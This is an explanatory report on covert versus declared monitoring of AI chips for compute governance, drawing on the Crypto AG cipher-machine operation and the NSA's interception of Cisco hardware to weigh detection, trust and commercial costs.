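# Covert and Declared Hardware Monitoring for AI Compute Governance

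## What it means to monitor AI chips openly or in secret

AI chips are specialised processors, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia makes for data centres, that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Compute governance means influencing AI development by tracking these chips, restricting them or checking their use. A government can monitor chips with a declared mechanism, a device or function that the monitored party knows about, or with a covert one, which that party does not know about. A covert device may catch a smuggler or treaty violator who would have evaded a known one. But if it is discovered, other buyers and treaty partners may suspect their own equipment too. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends largely on what the monitoring is for.

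### Why governments look to chips

Nvidia's H100 was one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025. It cost around $30,000, needed the power and cooling of a data centre, and did AI work tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary computer processor, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the campaigning website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 such chips linked together, though the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*.

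Data, algorithms and computing hardware (usually called compute) are the three basic inputs to an AI model. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged hardware the easiest of the three to govern in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study. Anyone can copy data or code, and the owner can hardly prove that no copy survives. Sastry and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are physical goods a seller can withhold, that large clusters of them draw enough power to be detectable, and that computing power is easy to measure. They added that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explained in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth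 memory AI chips need, and that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

These advantages have limits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known firms and unknown owners. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which it built from permits, company documents and satellite images, covered only 15% of the chips, so a chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Barnett also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so a violation needs fewer chips over time and the chips become easier to hide.

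A monitor might check where a chip is, who holds it or what it computes. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a way to check location in which a chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. The delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them, so an exporter could confirm that the chip is outside China without learning its exact position. Checking who holds a chip requires a registry that pairs each chip's identifier with an owner, and someone has to keep the registry accurate as chips change hands.

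Checking what a chip computes is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how inspectors could confirm that a known data centre is not running a training run above an agreed size, and that a model under evaluation is the one its developer really uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using power consumption and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud environments. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an operator who disguises the work.

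### Enforcing a rule and verifying an agreement

A state can use the same sensor to enforce its own law or to check whether a rival is keeping a promise, but the two uses have different requirements.

The leading example of enforcement is the United States' export controls, which have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. CNAS found that officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Creating a shell company takes hours or days, while investigating one can take years. In a later paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that significantly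 undermines the controls. An investigator who hides a tracker in a suspicious shipment needs to find the chips and, if the case reaches a court, to satisfy a judge, but does not need the smuggler's trust.

Lawful customers complicate this, because they buy the same product. In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* criticized two think-tank proposals for controls built into chips. A kill switch lets an outsider disable a product remotely, and the paper warned that domestic and foreign users would fear the US government unilaterally shutting down their computing clusters. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may turn to suppliers that look less politically encumbered. Neither forecast is based on a count of lost sales, but they show why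 a state has to consider how lawful customers will react, even when it is enforcing its own rules.

Verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. Harack and colleagues use "Prover" for the state that tries to show its compliance and "Verifier" for the state or international body that assesses the evidence. In an agreement between rivals, such as a joint limit on large training runs, each state may have to be both. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both states would rather hold back together than race, but neither wants to hold back while the other cheats, so restraint lasts only if each can detect cheating and respond to it.

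Harack and colleagues give verification three purposes: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting an honest state demonstrate its compliance. A secret sensor could detect violations, but it would deter only a state that suspected such sensors were in use. It could not help an honest state demonstrate compliance, because that state cannot cite readings from a device it does not know about.

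A state can verify unilaterally, without the other side's help, by spying or by using its own satellites and other remote collection systems, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Satellite images show the building and its cooling plant but not the computation inside. Espionage may reveal more, but a state that learns of a violation this way may be unable to prove it without exposing its source, a problem that political scientists call the disclosure dilemma.

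Cooperative verification requires the Prover to take part, by declaring its sites, admitting inspectors or installing agreed equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on chip use require a known owner who cooperates with inspectors, so they cannot cover a small secret data centre. The Prover also has reason to worry that inspectors will learn more than the agreement requires, such as the location of military computers. Harack and colleagues therefore base their schemes on declarations and agreed checks, and use intelligence gathering to find what a state has not declared.

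### Degrees of secrecy

A monitoring party can hide or declare a device's existence, its location, its design and when it is used. These are separate choices, and most real arrangements hide some and declare others.

The most extreme form of secret monitoring hides the device's existence. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Washington of doing this with location trackers concealed in shipments of AI servers. The recipients do not know to look for them.

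A chip's location can stay secret even when all parties have agreed to monitoring. Harack and colleagues discuss military chips under continuous agreed monitoring, where the monitoring hardware obscures the chips' position. The Prover hides the location, and the Verifier consents because it still learns what the chips are doing.

A company may announce a chip function but keep its circuitry secret, as is normal for advanced chips. Harack and colleagues recommend something close to the reverse for tests of AI models. Both sides would know exactly how the testing system works, but the Verifier would keep the content of the tests secret, for the same reason that an examiner doesn't reveal exam questions in advance.

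Arms control has accepted secrecy about timing more easily than other kinds of secrecy. In a challenge inspection the Verifier chooses the site, and in a random inspection the site is chosen by chance. In both cases the Prover has agreed to the procedure in advance but does not know when or where it will apply. States can abuse the right to inspect by demanding access for unrelated reasons, so the terms need careful drafting. A kill switch could also be declared in advance but used without warning, which troubles many buyers.

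People may object to a monitoring device even when it is openly declared. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which let government agencies access encrypted voice calls if they established their legal authority. The government argued for the chip in public, but critics still called the access a backdoor, a term that usually means a hidden way for someone other than a product's owner to read its data or control it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites the episode as a reason to expect scepticism about monitoring on AI chips, and calls for strong protections against abuse by governments.

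Watching an object from outside also differs from altering it. A satellite can photograph a data centre without changing it, whereas a secretly altered chip is no longer the product the buyer paid for. The alteration stays in the chip, where whoever planted it, and perhaps whoever finds it next, can use it. Some espionage falls between these cases, such as breaking into a network to read what is there.

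Harack and colleagues say verification should uncover chips "secretly modified to serve the sender's strategic goals," but the owner of an altered chip would struggle to find out. They know of no way to map the full structure of a finished chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, without destroying it, because the available method strips away one layer after another under a microscope. No one can prove that two chips are identical either, so finding nothing wrong with several dozen doesn't show that the next one is unaltered. Random sampling would still help if a cheat had to alter many chips, but not if a single altered chip gave access to a whole cluster. For the same reasons, an honest manufacturer cannot prove to a suspicious customer that a chip contains nothing extra.

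### Two tests for any monitor

Every monitoring mechanism, however secret, can be judged by whether it detects what it should and whether others will accept what it reports.

Detection depends on both what a sensor can measure and how cheats respond to it. Power readings can reveal a large cluster, but they are not enough on their own to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would cause false alarms. A cheat who knows about a sensor can try to remove it, distort its readings or keep chips away from it, which is the best argument for hiding it.

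Whether others accept monitoring evidence depends on who they are. In export enforcement, the evidence has to convince courts, allied governments and foreign customers. Under a treaty, the audience includes the accused state and the states that would have to act on the accusation. An accused state can dismiss a hidden device's readings as forgeries, and a third country that never examined the device has little basis for deciding who is right.

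Barnett argues that monitoring fails if states think subversion is likely enough, even if nobody has cheated. They would then have to let one another see everything their chips run or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Either option is far more burdensome than a sensor that both sides trust.

Declared devices do not pass these tests automatically. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that nobody had shown that hardware-based monitoring works at scale, that a well-resourced attacker could compromise some mechanisms, and that careless implementation could harm users. Ansari found that the mechanisms most useful for treaties, such as on-chip meters that count computations, are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. He would accept tamper-evident equipment,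 which leaves a visible or recorded trace of interference, because no device can withstand every attack by a determined state.

### Proposals for secretly altered chips

A search of the published literature up to early December 2026 found no proposal that AI governance should rest on secretly altered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to a census. They sorted the measures in eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements into categories that include inspectors, cameras, mechanisms on and off the chip, satellites and interviews. Four of the eight proposals include kill switches, and two include cyber or signals intelligence. No category covers chips altered without their owner's knowledge. Because they grouped similar measures together, their tables could hide a passing mention of such chips, but not a proposal built around them.

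David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that "some pundits and policymakers" wanted controls that could disable GPUs remotely "without user knowledge and consent", but he named none of them. Advocates of monitoring have publicly rejected secret controls. CNAS holds that well-designed mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and the CAIS Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, defends a US bill on location checks by saying that it forbids backdoors and kill switches. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes added hardware that would act as a trusted third party between states, which it could not do if one of them had secretly installed it.

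A government that planned to alter chips covertly would have no reason to publish the plan, so the gap in the literature is weak evidence about classified programmes. Public knowledge of secret hardware alteration comes from the operations of intelligence services, which altered cipher machines and network equipment before anyone proposed governing AI through its chips.

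## Crypto AG: rigged cipher machines sold to more than 100 governments

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold governments cipher machines for encrypting their messages. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in 1970. They supplied most of its customers with machines whose messages American and German codebreakers could read. Journalists in the United States, Germany and Switzerland exposed the operation in February 2020. AFP, in *US, German spies plundered global secrets via Swiss encryption firm* (2020), put the number of customer countries at about 120. The agencies called the operation Thesaurus and renamed it Rubicon in 1987. The company's codename was Minerva.

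Most of the inside story comes from a 96-page history that the CIA completed in 2004 and from the recollections of retired BND officers. In *Cryptography and the Global South*, Dover and Aldrich warn that both are self-congratulatory. They trust the main points because the two services wrote in opposition to each other and still agreed on the essentials, and because Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), confirmed the material. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, also examined the CIA history. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), it accepted the history as genuine but found errors in its details about Switzerland. Figures for how many messages the agencies read come largely from the agencies themselves.

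### From an understanding to ownership

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish engineer, made his fortune in the Second World War, when the US Army adopted his portable cipher machine and the typewriter maker Smith-Corona built about 140,000 of them. In the early 1950s he moved his business to Switzerland and developed a new machine that American codebreakers expected to find very hard to break. William Friedman, the leading American cryptographer and a friend of Hagelin's since the 1930s, proposed that Hagelin sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved and weaker ones to everyone else. In return, the Americans would compensate him for lost sales.

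Accounts differ on how firm the deal was. Dover and Aldrich write that Friedman and Hagelin settled it over dinner in Washington in 1951. In Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, who advised the journalists on technical matters, write that US officials turned down Friedman's proposal twice, and that Hagelin went home and behaved as if they had accepted it. Nobody put the terms in writing until the CIA signed a licensing agreement with Hagelin in November 1960. The informal deal had already failed once, in 1957, when Hagelin had unsold stock piling up and quietly sold 347 of the new machines to countries he was supposed to refuse.

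Until the mid-1960s the Americans mostly withheld strong machines from countries whose messages they wanted to read. When electronic models began to replace mechanical ones, the NSA designed the ciphers for the new machines, which let it place machines it could break almost anywhere in the world. In 1967 a French official offered to buy Crypto AG for the French and German governments. After two years of hesitation in Washington, the Americans joined the Germans and shut the French out, and in June 1970 the CIA and the BND each paid half of the roughly $7 million price. A chain of trustees and a Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners. The German engineering company Siemens supplied technical advisers and was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked.

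The rigged machines produced ciphers that were weaker than their buyers believed. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, and it needed powerful computers to break them. Some press accounts in the 1990s described machines that gave away their secret keys, but Dover and Aldrich call this untrue, and Crypto Museum knows of only one such model, a device for encrypting speech.

Only a handful of Crypto AG's staff knew who owned the company, so honest engineers kept fixing the weaknesses the owners had planted. When Syria complained about weak encryption in the 1970s, the head of research and development, Peter Frutiger, installed a secure cipher, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic. The chief executive dismissed him in March 1977, against the wishes of the NSA and the CIA, which thought he would be more dangerous as a resentful former employee than as a troublesome current one.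 Frutiger told a Swiss newspaper in 2020 that he had known about the rigging all along and had left for reasons of conscience.

The partners also disagreed about whom to spy on. According to Reuvers and Simons, the partners first agreed that every NATO member, along with Sweden and Switzerland, could buy secure machines. The NSA then took one ally after another off that list, and by the late 1980s its targets included Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. The BND objected to reading its allies' messages but had little means of stopping the NSA. The allies could not object because they did not know about the arrangement.

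### What the machines yielded

Reuvers and Simons report that by 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and would have read 29% or less without Crypto AG. Dover and Aldrich found that by the early 1980s Crypto AG machines provided more than half the intelligence from the NSA group covering countries outside the Soviet Union and Asia. The customers were paying for this surveillance. Around 1980 the company held a cash reserve of about $20 million, and the BND spent much of its share on other operations.

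Officials single out the September 1978 talks at Camp David, where President Jimmy Carter brought the leaders of Egypt and Israel to negotiate a peace. The Americans read Egypt's messages to other Arab states as Egypt sent them, so Carter could judge where concessions were possible. Another example is the hostage crisis of November 1979 to January 1981, when Iran held 52 Americans. Both Iran and Algeria, which mediated, used Crypto AG machines. Inman, who then ran the NSA, said the agency could answer Carter's questions about thinking in Tehran roughly 85% of the time. Dover and Aldrich add that leaders rarely record how intelligence changed a decision, so nobody can say whether either negotiation would have ended differently without it.

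Britain read Argentine messages during the 1982 Falklands War, but accounts differ on how. Dover and Aldrich say that intercepts were passed to the British government and imply that the Americans supplied them. Reuvers and Simons, who last revised their account in December 2022, write that the NSA refused to help, and that British codebreakers broke the ciphers themselves after the Dutch navy shared its knowledge of the machines. If Reuvers and Simons are right, Britain broke the ciphers without having a share in Crypto AG.

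Reading a government's messages also meant learning of its crimes. The Argentine navy, a Crypto AG customer, led the military regime's campaign of murder and torture. *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices*, published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research centre, reports that the South American dictatorships that worked together to hunt down their opponents used the machines. Peter Kornbluh, an analyst at the Archive, repeated a question from the Washington Post's reporting about what US officials knew and whether they had a duty to expose or stop the abuses (Kornbluh, 2020). A public protest based on the messages might have warned the regimes that someone was reading them.

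The Soviet Union and China, the two states that mattered most to American codebreakers, never bought Crypto AG's machines, because both were suspicious of the company's origins. Washington learned something about Soviet activity from the operation, but only by reading the messages of governments that dealt with Moscow.

The Soviet Union may have gained from the rigging. BND officers concluded by 2012 that Soviet bloc services had read Crypto AG traffic, and a defector from the signals branch of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told German television the same. According to the defector, some of the KGB's best information during the Lebanon crisis of the 1980s came from cables that the ambassador of Greece, a NATO member, sent to Athens on a Crypto AG machine. The CIA's historians, writing in 2004, did not know whether Moscow had broken the machines.

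Other states exploited the same weakness. In 2020, the Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs revealed that Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had run a codebreaking alliance, called Maximator, which could read Crypto AG ciphers. The CIA and the BND could not control who exploited the deliberate flaw, because anyone who learned enough about it and had the necessary computers could do so.

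### Leaks that did not end the operation

People suspected Crypto AG almost from the start of the operation. Two NSA employees defected to Moscow in 1960 and told a press conference that the United States was reading the messages of its own allies. In 1982 the journalist James Bamford published a history of the NSA that pointed to Crypto AG by name. The company dismissed his account as a rumour meant to frighten poorer countries away from good Swiss machines.

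In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told Swiss police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered weaknesses built into machines for export. The Swiss army's signals office took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. Even with the machine and the former insider's account of what to look for, the office reported a year later that it could neither prove nor rule out the alteration, although the circuitry did not match the user documentation.

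President Ronald Reagan made the most reckless disclosure after a bomb exploded in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque, in April 1986. To justify an air strike on Tripoli, he deliberately revealed that intercepted messages implicated Libya, a Crypto AG customer. The CIA, the NSA and their British and German counterparts feared that customers everywhere would conclude their machines were rigged, but hardly any did. Iran questioned Hans Bühler, the company's leading salesman in the region, about the rumours but went on using the machines. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, between 80% and 90% of Iran's total traffic.

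In March 1992, six years after the bombing, Bühler flew to Tehran on a routine sales trip. The Iranian authorities arrested him on charges that included spying and bribery and held him for nine months. The BND secretly paid the $1 million bail after the White House forbade the CIA to contribute half. Because the charges never mentioned rigged machines, the CIA later guessed that Iran had seized him to bargain for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. Crypto AG dismissed him soon after his return, again against its owners' wishes. Bühler, who had sold the machines in good faith, told reporters that they were rigged, and in March 1994 he said on television that the BND was behind the company.

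Swiss federal police reopened their inquiries and questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the firm. Only two could describe any manipulation at first hand. The police traced the firm's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation backed by German capital but could get no further, and they closed the case in May 1995 without identifying the owners. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 who owned Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company.

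The affair convinced the BND, which was already worried about rising costs and about spying on its European partners, that the risk of exposure had grown too great. The CIA bought the BND's share for about $17 million and became sole owner on 30 June 1994. The Baltimore Sun published a detailed investigation in December 1995, and by 1996 Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Italy and Saudi Arabia had cancelled or suspended contracts.

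It is hard to say how much of that decline the leaks caused. Crypto AG had its first year without a profit in 1987, five years before Bühler's arrest. By then, researchers were publishing strong encryption methods, and more governments were building their own ciphers. The press reports also did not end the operation. The GPDel found that Swiss intelligence was still collecting details of the weak machines after 2001, with American consent, to read foreign messages itself.

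### Why customers stayed

When customers complained about a weakness, Crypto AG generally fixed it. Egypt and Italy found a weakness in one model in 1976, and the Argentine navy found another in 1979. Each time, the company supplied an improved cipher that fixed the weakness the customer had noticed but still let the NSA read the traffic with more computing power. From about 1980, Kjell Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who knew about the operation, handled the most difficult customers. He won people over by admitting the faults of older models. After the Falklands War, angry Argentine officials summoned him to Buenos Aires. He told them that the British had broken only their old-fashioned voice scramblers and that the main machines were safe, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

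Some governments may have understood the risk and accepted it. Dover and Aldrich argue that competent Argentine cryptographers would have seen that the repairs were inadequate. They infer that Argentina preferred American eavesdropping to Chilean eavesdropping, at least until the war with Britain. Pakistan likewise worried more about India than about the United States. This explanation fits less well in the Middle East, where Iran bought heavily while treating the United States as an enemy.

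Switching suppliers was expensive, and the new supplier might also be compromised. Egypt eventually turned to an Austrian manufacturer that the BND also controlled. When Chile threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence, which he could promise because the NSA had a say in the decision. The Swiss defence ministry told the GPDel in 2007 that many manufacturers deliberately weakened machines for certain customers, and that the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice. Some governments made their own equipment, as Iraq did on Saddam Hussein's orders.

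Buyers of AI chips today would also struggle to prove a suspicion about the hardware, and would have few other suppliers. Buyers of cipher machines have reason to test them for weaknesses because the machines protect secrets, yet Crypto AG's customers failed to establish the truth for decades. The company's long survival shows that customers can tolerate a great deal of suspicion, but not that they trusted the equipment.

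### What exposure cost Switzerland

Much of Crypto AG's appeal came from being Swiss. Buyers assumed that a company in a neutral country had no reason to spy on them, and the GPDel noted that foreign services may want a Swiss firm as cover for this reason. The GPDel opened a formal inquiry on 13 February 2020, two days after the first reports, interviewed 32 current and former officials, and published its findings that November.

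The GPDel concluded that Swiss intelligence had collected information lawfully, and that its later dealings with the Americans amounted to cooperation between intelligence services. Switzerland therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. The inquiry mainly criticized the heads of the Swiss service for not telling the ministers responsible for them until 2019. In 2017, one director refused to accept a written note on the subject, and so kept the matter from his minister for another two years.

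The affair hurt the business of firms that had taken over parts of Crypto AG when its owners broke it up in 2018. On 20 December 2019, shortly before the press reports appeared, the economics ministry withdrew the general export licences of two successors, Crypto International and TCG Legacy. It then supported a criminal complaint about exports from before 2018, and police seized nearly 400 devices. In June 2020 the government postponed decisions on 15 individual export applications until the prosecutors had finished, although the export control law gave no ground for refusing them. The GPDel called the withdrawal of the licences unlawful and the complaint an attempt to hand a political problem to the courts. It also found that the defence ministry, which relied on successor firms for its own encryption, had not seriously examined what would happen if they failed.

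The Swiss government rejected much of this in *Fall Crypto AG* (2021). It defended the withdrawal as a sensible precaution while doubts remained about the firms' internal controls. Prosecutors had by then closed the criminal case. They accepted that Crypto AG had exported weakened machines, but found that the cooperation between the services had a sufficient legal basis from 2002 onwards. The government also denied any breach of neutrality, arguing that the relevant article of the 1907 Hague Convention concerns restrictions that a neutral state places on warring parties. It added that Switzerland's credibility abroad had not suffered and that other states had hardly reacted.

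Other governments' silence is weaker evidence than the Swiss government suggested. Several of the states best placed to complain had themselves been reading messages encrypted on the machines, and governments that had bought them had little to gain from publicizing it. The Bundesrat counted official reactions, so it would have missed a ministry that quietly stopped buying Swiss equipment.

The GPDel was more worried about imported equipment. Checks had never found a weak machine among those Crypto AG sold to the Swiss authorities. The GPDel attributed this partly to the authorities' ability to test the devices and influence their design, which they had because the supplier developed and built the machines in Switzerland. It concluded that the state could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Few countries could apply that rule to AI chips, because TSMC's factories in Taiwan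 make so much of the world's supply.

Dover and Aldrich argue that American alarm about Chinese equipment in 5G mobile networks reflects the United States' own experience of using a private company to spy on that company's customers.

### Intelligence that only the owners could use

Crypto AG's owners never needed anyone else to believe the intelligence they got from its machines. Carter had to trust the NSA, but Egypt and Iran did not. Verifying a treaty would have required convincing other governments as well. If a Crypto AG customer had been honouring a treaty, its messages might have reassured Washington, but Washington could not have told other governments why.

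Reagan's 1986 statements about Libya, which described what the messages contained, came closest to turning the intercepts into public evidence. To check his claims, a sceptical government would have needed the original intercepts and an explanation of how the NSA had read them, which would have alerted every other customer. Reagan faced this disclosure dilemma, and his partial disclosure did little damage to the operation largely because so few customers acted on it.

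The method was also limited to what Crypto AG could sell. The NSA separately gained access to foreign equipment by intercepting other companies' products in transit and altering them before delivery, a practice that became public in 2013 and 2014.

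## Interception of computer hardware by the NSA, disclosed in 2013 and 2014

Interdiction is the NSA's term for intercepting goods in transit, in this case to alter them before delivery. The agency was doing this to computers and network equipment by 2010, according to internal documents that journalists published between December 2013 and January 2015. Unlike the CIA and the BND, which had to buy Crypto AG to get rigged machines to their targets, the NSA could use ordinary products from well-known companies. Those companies said they were not involved.

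### What the documents described

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large number of the agency's documents in 2013. The first reports, that June, dealt with telephone and internet surveillance. The interception of hardware came to light on 29 December, when the German magazine Der Spiegel described Tailored Access Operations (TAO), an NSA unit that specialises in getting into computers. Computerworld's *NSA intercepts computer deliveries to plant spyware* recounted how, when a person, agency or company under surveillance ordered a new computer, TAO could divert the delivery to a secret workshop and add software or components that gave the NSA access. Der Spiegel did not say where it got its documents, so Snowden may not have been the source of all of them.

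Der Spiegel reported that TAO's work ranged from counterterrorism to cyber attacks and traditional espionage, according to VentureBeat's *NSA's top secret hacking unit TAO in Texas targets companies*. The Associated Press (2013) reported that an unnamed intelligence official credited the unit with some of the most significant intelligence the country had ever seen.

In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* reproduced an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010 with photographs of agency staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco was the world's largest maker of routers and switches. The parcels that TAO opened were on their way to organisations under surveillance, whose names remained secret, according to Business Insider's *Photos Of The NSA's Secret Workshop Where It Intercepts Packages*. NSA staff ranked intercepting shipments among TAO's "most productive operations",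 as quoted in Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*.

Der Spiegel published a fuller version of the document in January 2015, and the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted a passage from it that March in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015). In the case it described, altered equipment bought by Syria's state telephone company gave the NSA access to a network several months after the interception. The NSA had expected to reach the country's internet backbone and found that it had also reached the mobile telephone network.

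None of these documents shows how many shipments the NSA altered.

### The official defence

The NSA has never publicly confirmed or denied the practice. It came closest to answering in May 2014, when it told the technology site CNET that it was interested only in "valid foreign intelligence targets" and relied on American products to protect the nation's most sensitive information. It declined to discuss specific activities. linkvision (2014) reposted the statements in *Military And Intelligence News Briefs*.

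The NSA had made the same argument about other programmes. In October 2013, two months before Der Spiegel's report, the NSA (2013) said that terrorists and weapons proliferators used the same commercial networks as everyone else, and that it had to look for them there. In March 2014, responding to reports that it had infected millions of computers, the agency said that it used its technical capabilities only for lawful foreign intelligence and tailored its operations to their purpose (NSA, *Statement in Response to Press Allegations*, 2014).

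The leaked newsletter supports this defence up to a point, because TAO selected particular parcels bound for particular recipients, a method poorly suited to spying on everyone. But a target can be a telephone company with millions of subscribers, as in Syria, and the people whose calls cross the altered equipment are not targets in any ordinary sense. Outsiders also had no way to check the list of recipients, and the defence did not help customers find out whether a particular router was safe.

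### What the manufacturers objected to

Der Spiegel's reports named products from Cisco, Dell, Juniper Networks, Samsung, Seagate, Western Digital and the Chinese company Huawei, among others. In the following days, officials at many of these companies denied helping any government weaken their products, according to eWeek's *Cisco, Dell, Others Push Back at NSA Spying*.

Cisco's response went furthest, perhaps because its name was on the box in the photograph. Its general counsel, Mark Chandler, published *Internet security necessary for global technology economy* on the company's blog on 13 May 2014. He wrote that Cisco obeyed American export law and refused to sell to certain customers and destinations. In return, he argued, it should be able to count on the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries. He also asked governments to report security flaws promptly to manufacturers,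 unless a court found a compelling reason for a temporary delay, and to set clear rules for data that American companies' subsidiaries hold abroad. Without such rules, he warned, customers would look for products that they believed, "rightly or wrongly", to be beyond the government's reach.

Two days later John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, wrote to President Barack Obama, "We simply cannot operate this way" (Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). Chambers accepted that the threats to national security were real, but he asked for "rules of the road" that would serve security without damaging commerce. He warned that the allegations, if true, would hurt global sales of all American network technology. The following week he told reporters that distrust of the supply chain "breaks down what the Internet is all about" (Network Computing, *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers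 To Ask Obama For Changes*).

Cisco also acted on its own, and by March 2015 it was offering to ship sensitive customers' equipment to addresses that had no connection with them. It was taking precautions against its own government on behalf of foreign buyers, even though that government allowed the sales.

### Why every buyer had reason to wonder

If, hypothetically, the NSA altered one router in every 100,000, a dentist's office could ignore the risk. A foreign ministry could not rely on that average, because the NSA chose which recipients to target and the ministry did not know whether it was one of them. Its own risk might be close to zero or close to certainty, and it could not tell which from the delivered box.

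The usual ways of reassuring a customer do not work when equipment may have been intercepted in transit. Cisco could vouch for a router's condition when it left the factory, but not for what happened to it afterward. The NSA could promise a customer that it was not a target, but would presumably tell a target the same thing. The customer could examine the equipment, but to detect tampering it would need to know what an unaltered unit looked like, down to its components.

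Readers raised many of these concerns in comments on Chandler's post. One, who was sitting beside two large Cisco routers, asked how he could be sure that the data passing through them was safe. Another wondered whether an altered unit sent back to Cisco for repair might end up with a customer who had never been a target. A third, who managed a large technology budget, said he would buy only products that let him detect tampering, and asked whether he could trust the Cisco equipment he already had. Several assumed that Cisco had cooperated, although the documents suggest that the NSA had to intercept parcels in transit. These angry comments are not a representative sample, but they show suspicion spreading from the few altered units to the whole brand and to equipment that people had owned for years.

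The problem is worse for a state that is negotiating an agreement on AI chips. The NSA's assurance that it pursues only valid foreign intelligence targets may reassure a foreign hospital, but not a rival government, which is clearly such a target. That government would have to assume that the NSA might have tampered with any American server it imported, or with any monitoring equipment that Washington supplied under a treaty.

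### Cisco's orders

The worst news about Cisco's sales came after Snowden's first disclosures but before the public had read about interdiction, so it doesn't support the common claim among commentators that those sales prove the damage. In the quarter that ended on 26 October 2013, orders from emerging markets fell 12% from a year earlier, after growing 13% two quarters before. Orders fell 30% in Russia, 25% in Brazil and 18% each in China, India and Mexico (Cisco's *Q1 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013)).

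Even the general surveillance scandal explained only part of the fall. When an analyst asked about the NSA, Chambers said it was a factor in China but that its effect across emerging markets was "fairly nominal". Rob Lloyd, Cisco's head of sales, added that it was making customers stop and rethink. Frank Calderoni, the finance chief, told Reuters that he could not easily separate politics from the economy, according to BIIA's *Cisco results buffeted by macroeconomic conditions*. IBM's revenue from emerging markets had also dropped 9%, and Goldman Sachs attributed two-thirds of Cisco's recent troubles to the company's own problems and one-third to the world economy, as Kelleher (2013) reported in *Cisco may now be better at seeing the future than thriving*. China also had its own grievance, because a 2012 report from the US Congress had all but shut the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and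 ZTE out of the American market, as Time noted.

The next quarter closed about four weeks after Der Spiegel's report, and the decline in emerging-market orders shrank to 3%, according to eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets*. The decline widened again to 7% in Cisco's May 2014 results, with Russia down 28% and Brazil 27%. Lincoln Daily News (2014) mentioned stronger competition, and Russia had annexed Crimea during the quarter, leading to Western sanctions. Orders should have fallen more steeply after December 2013 if interdiction had been driving customers away across the developing world, but they did not.

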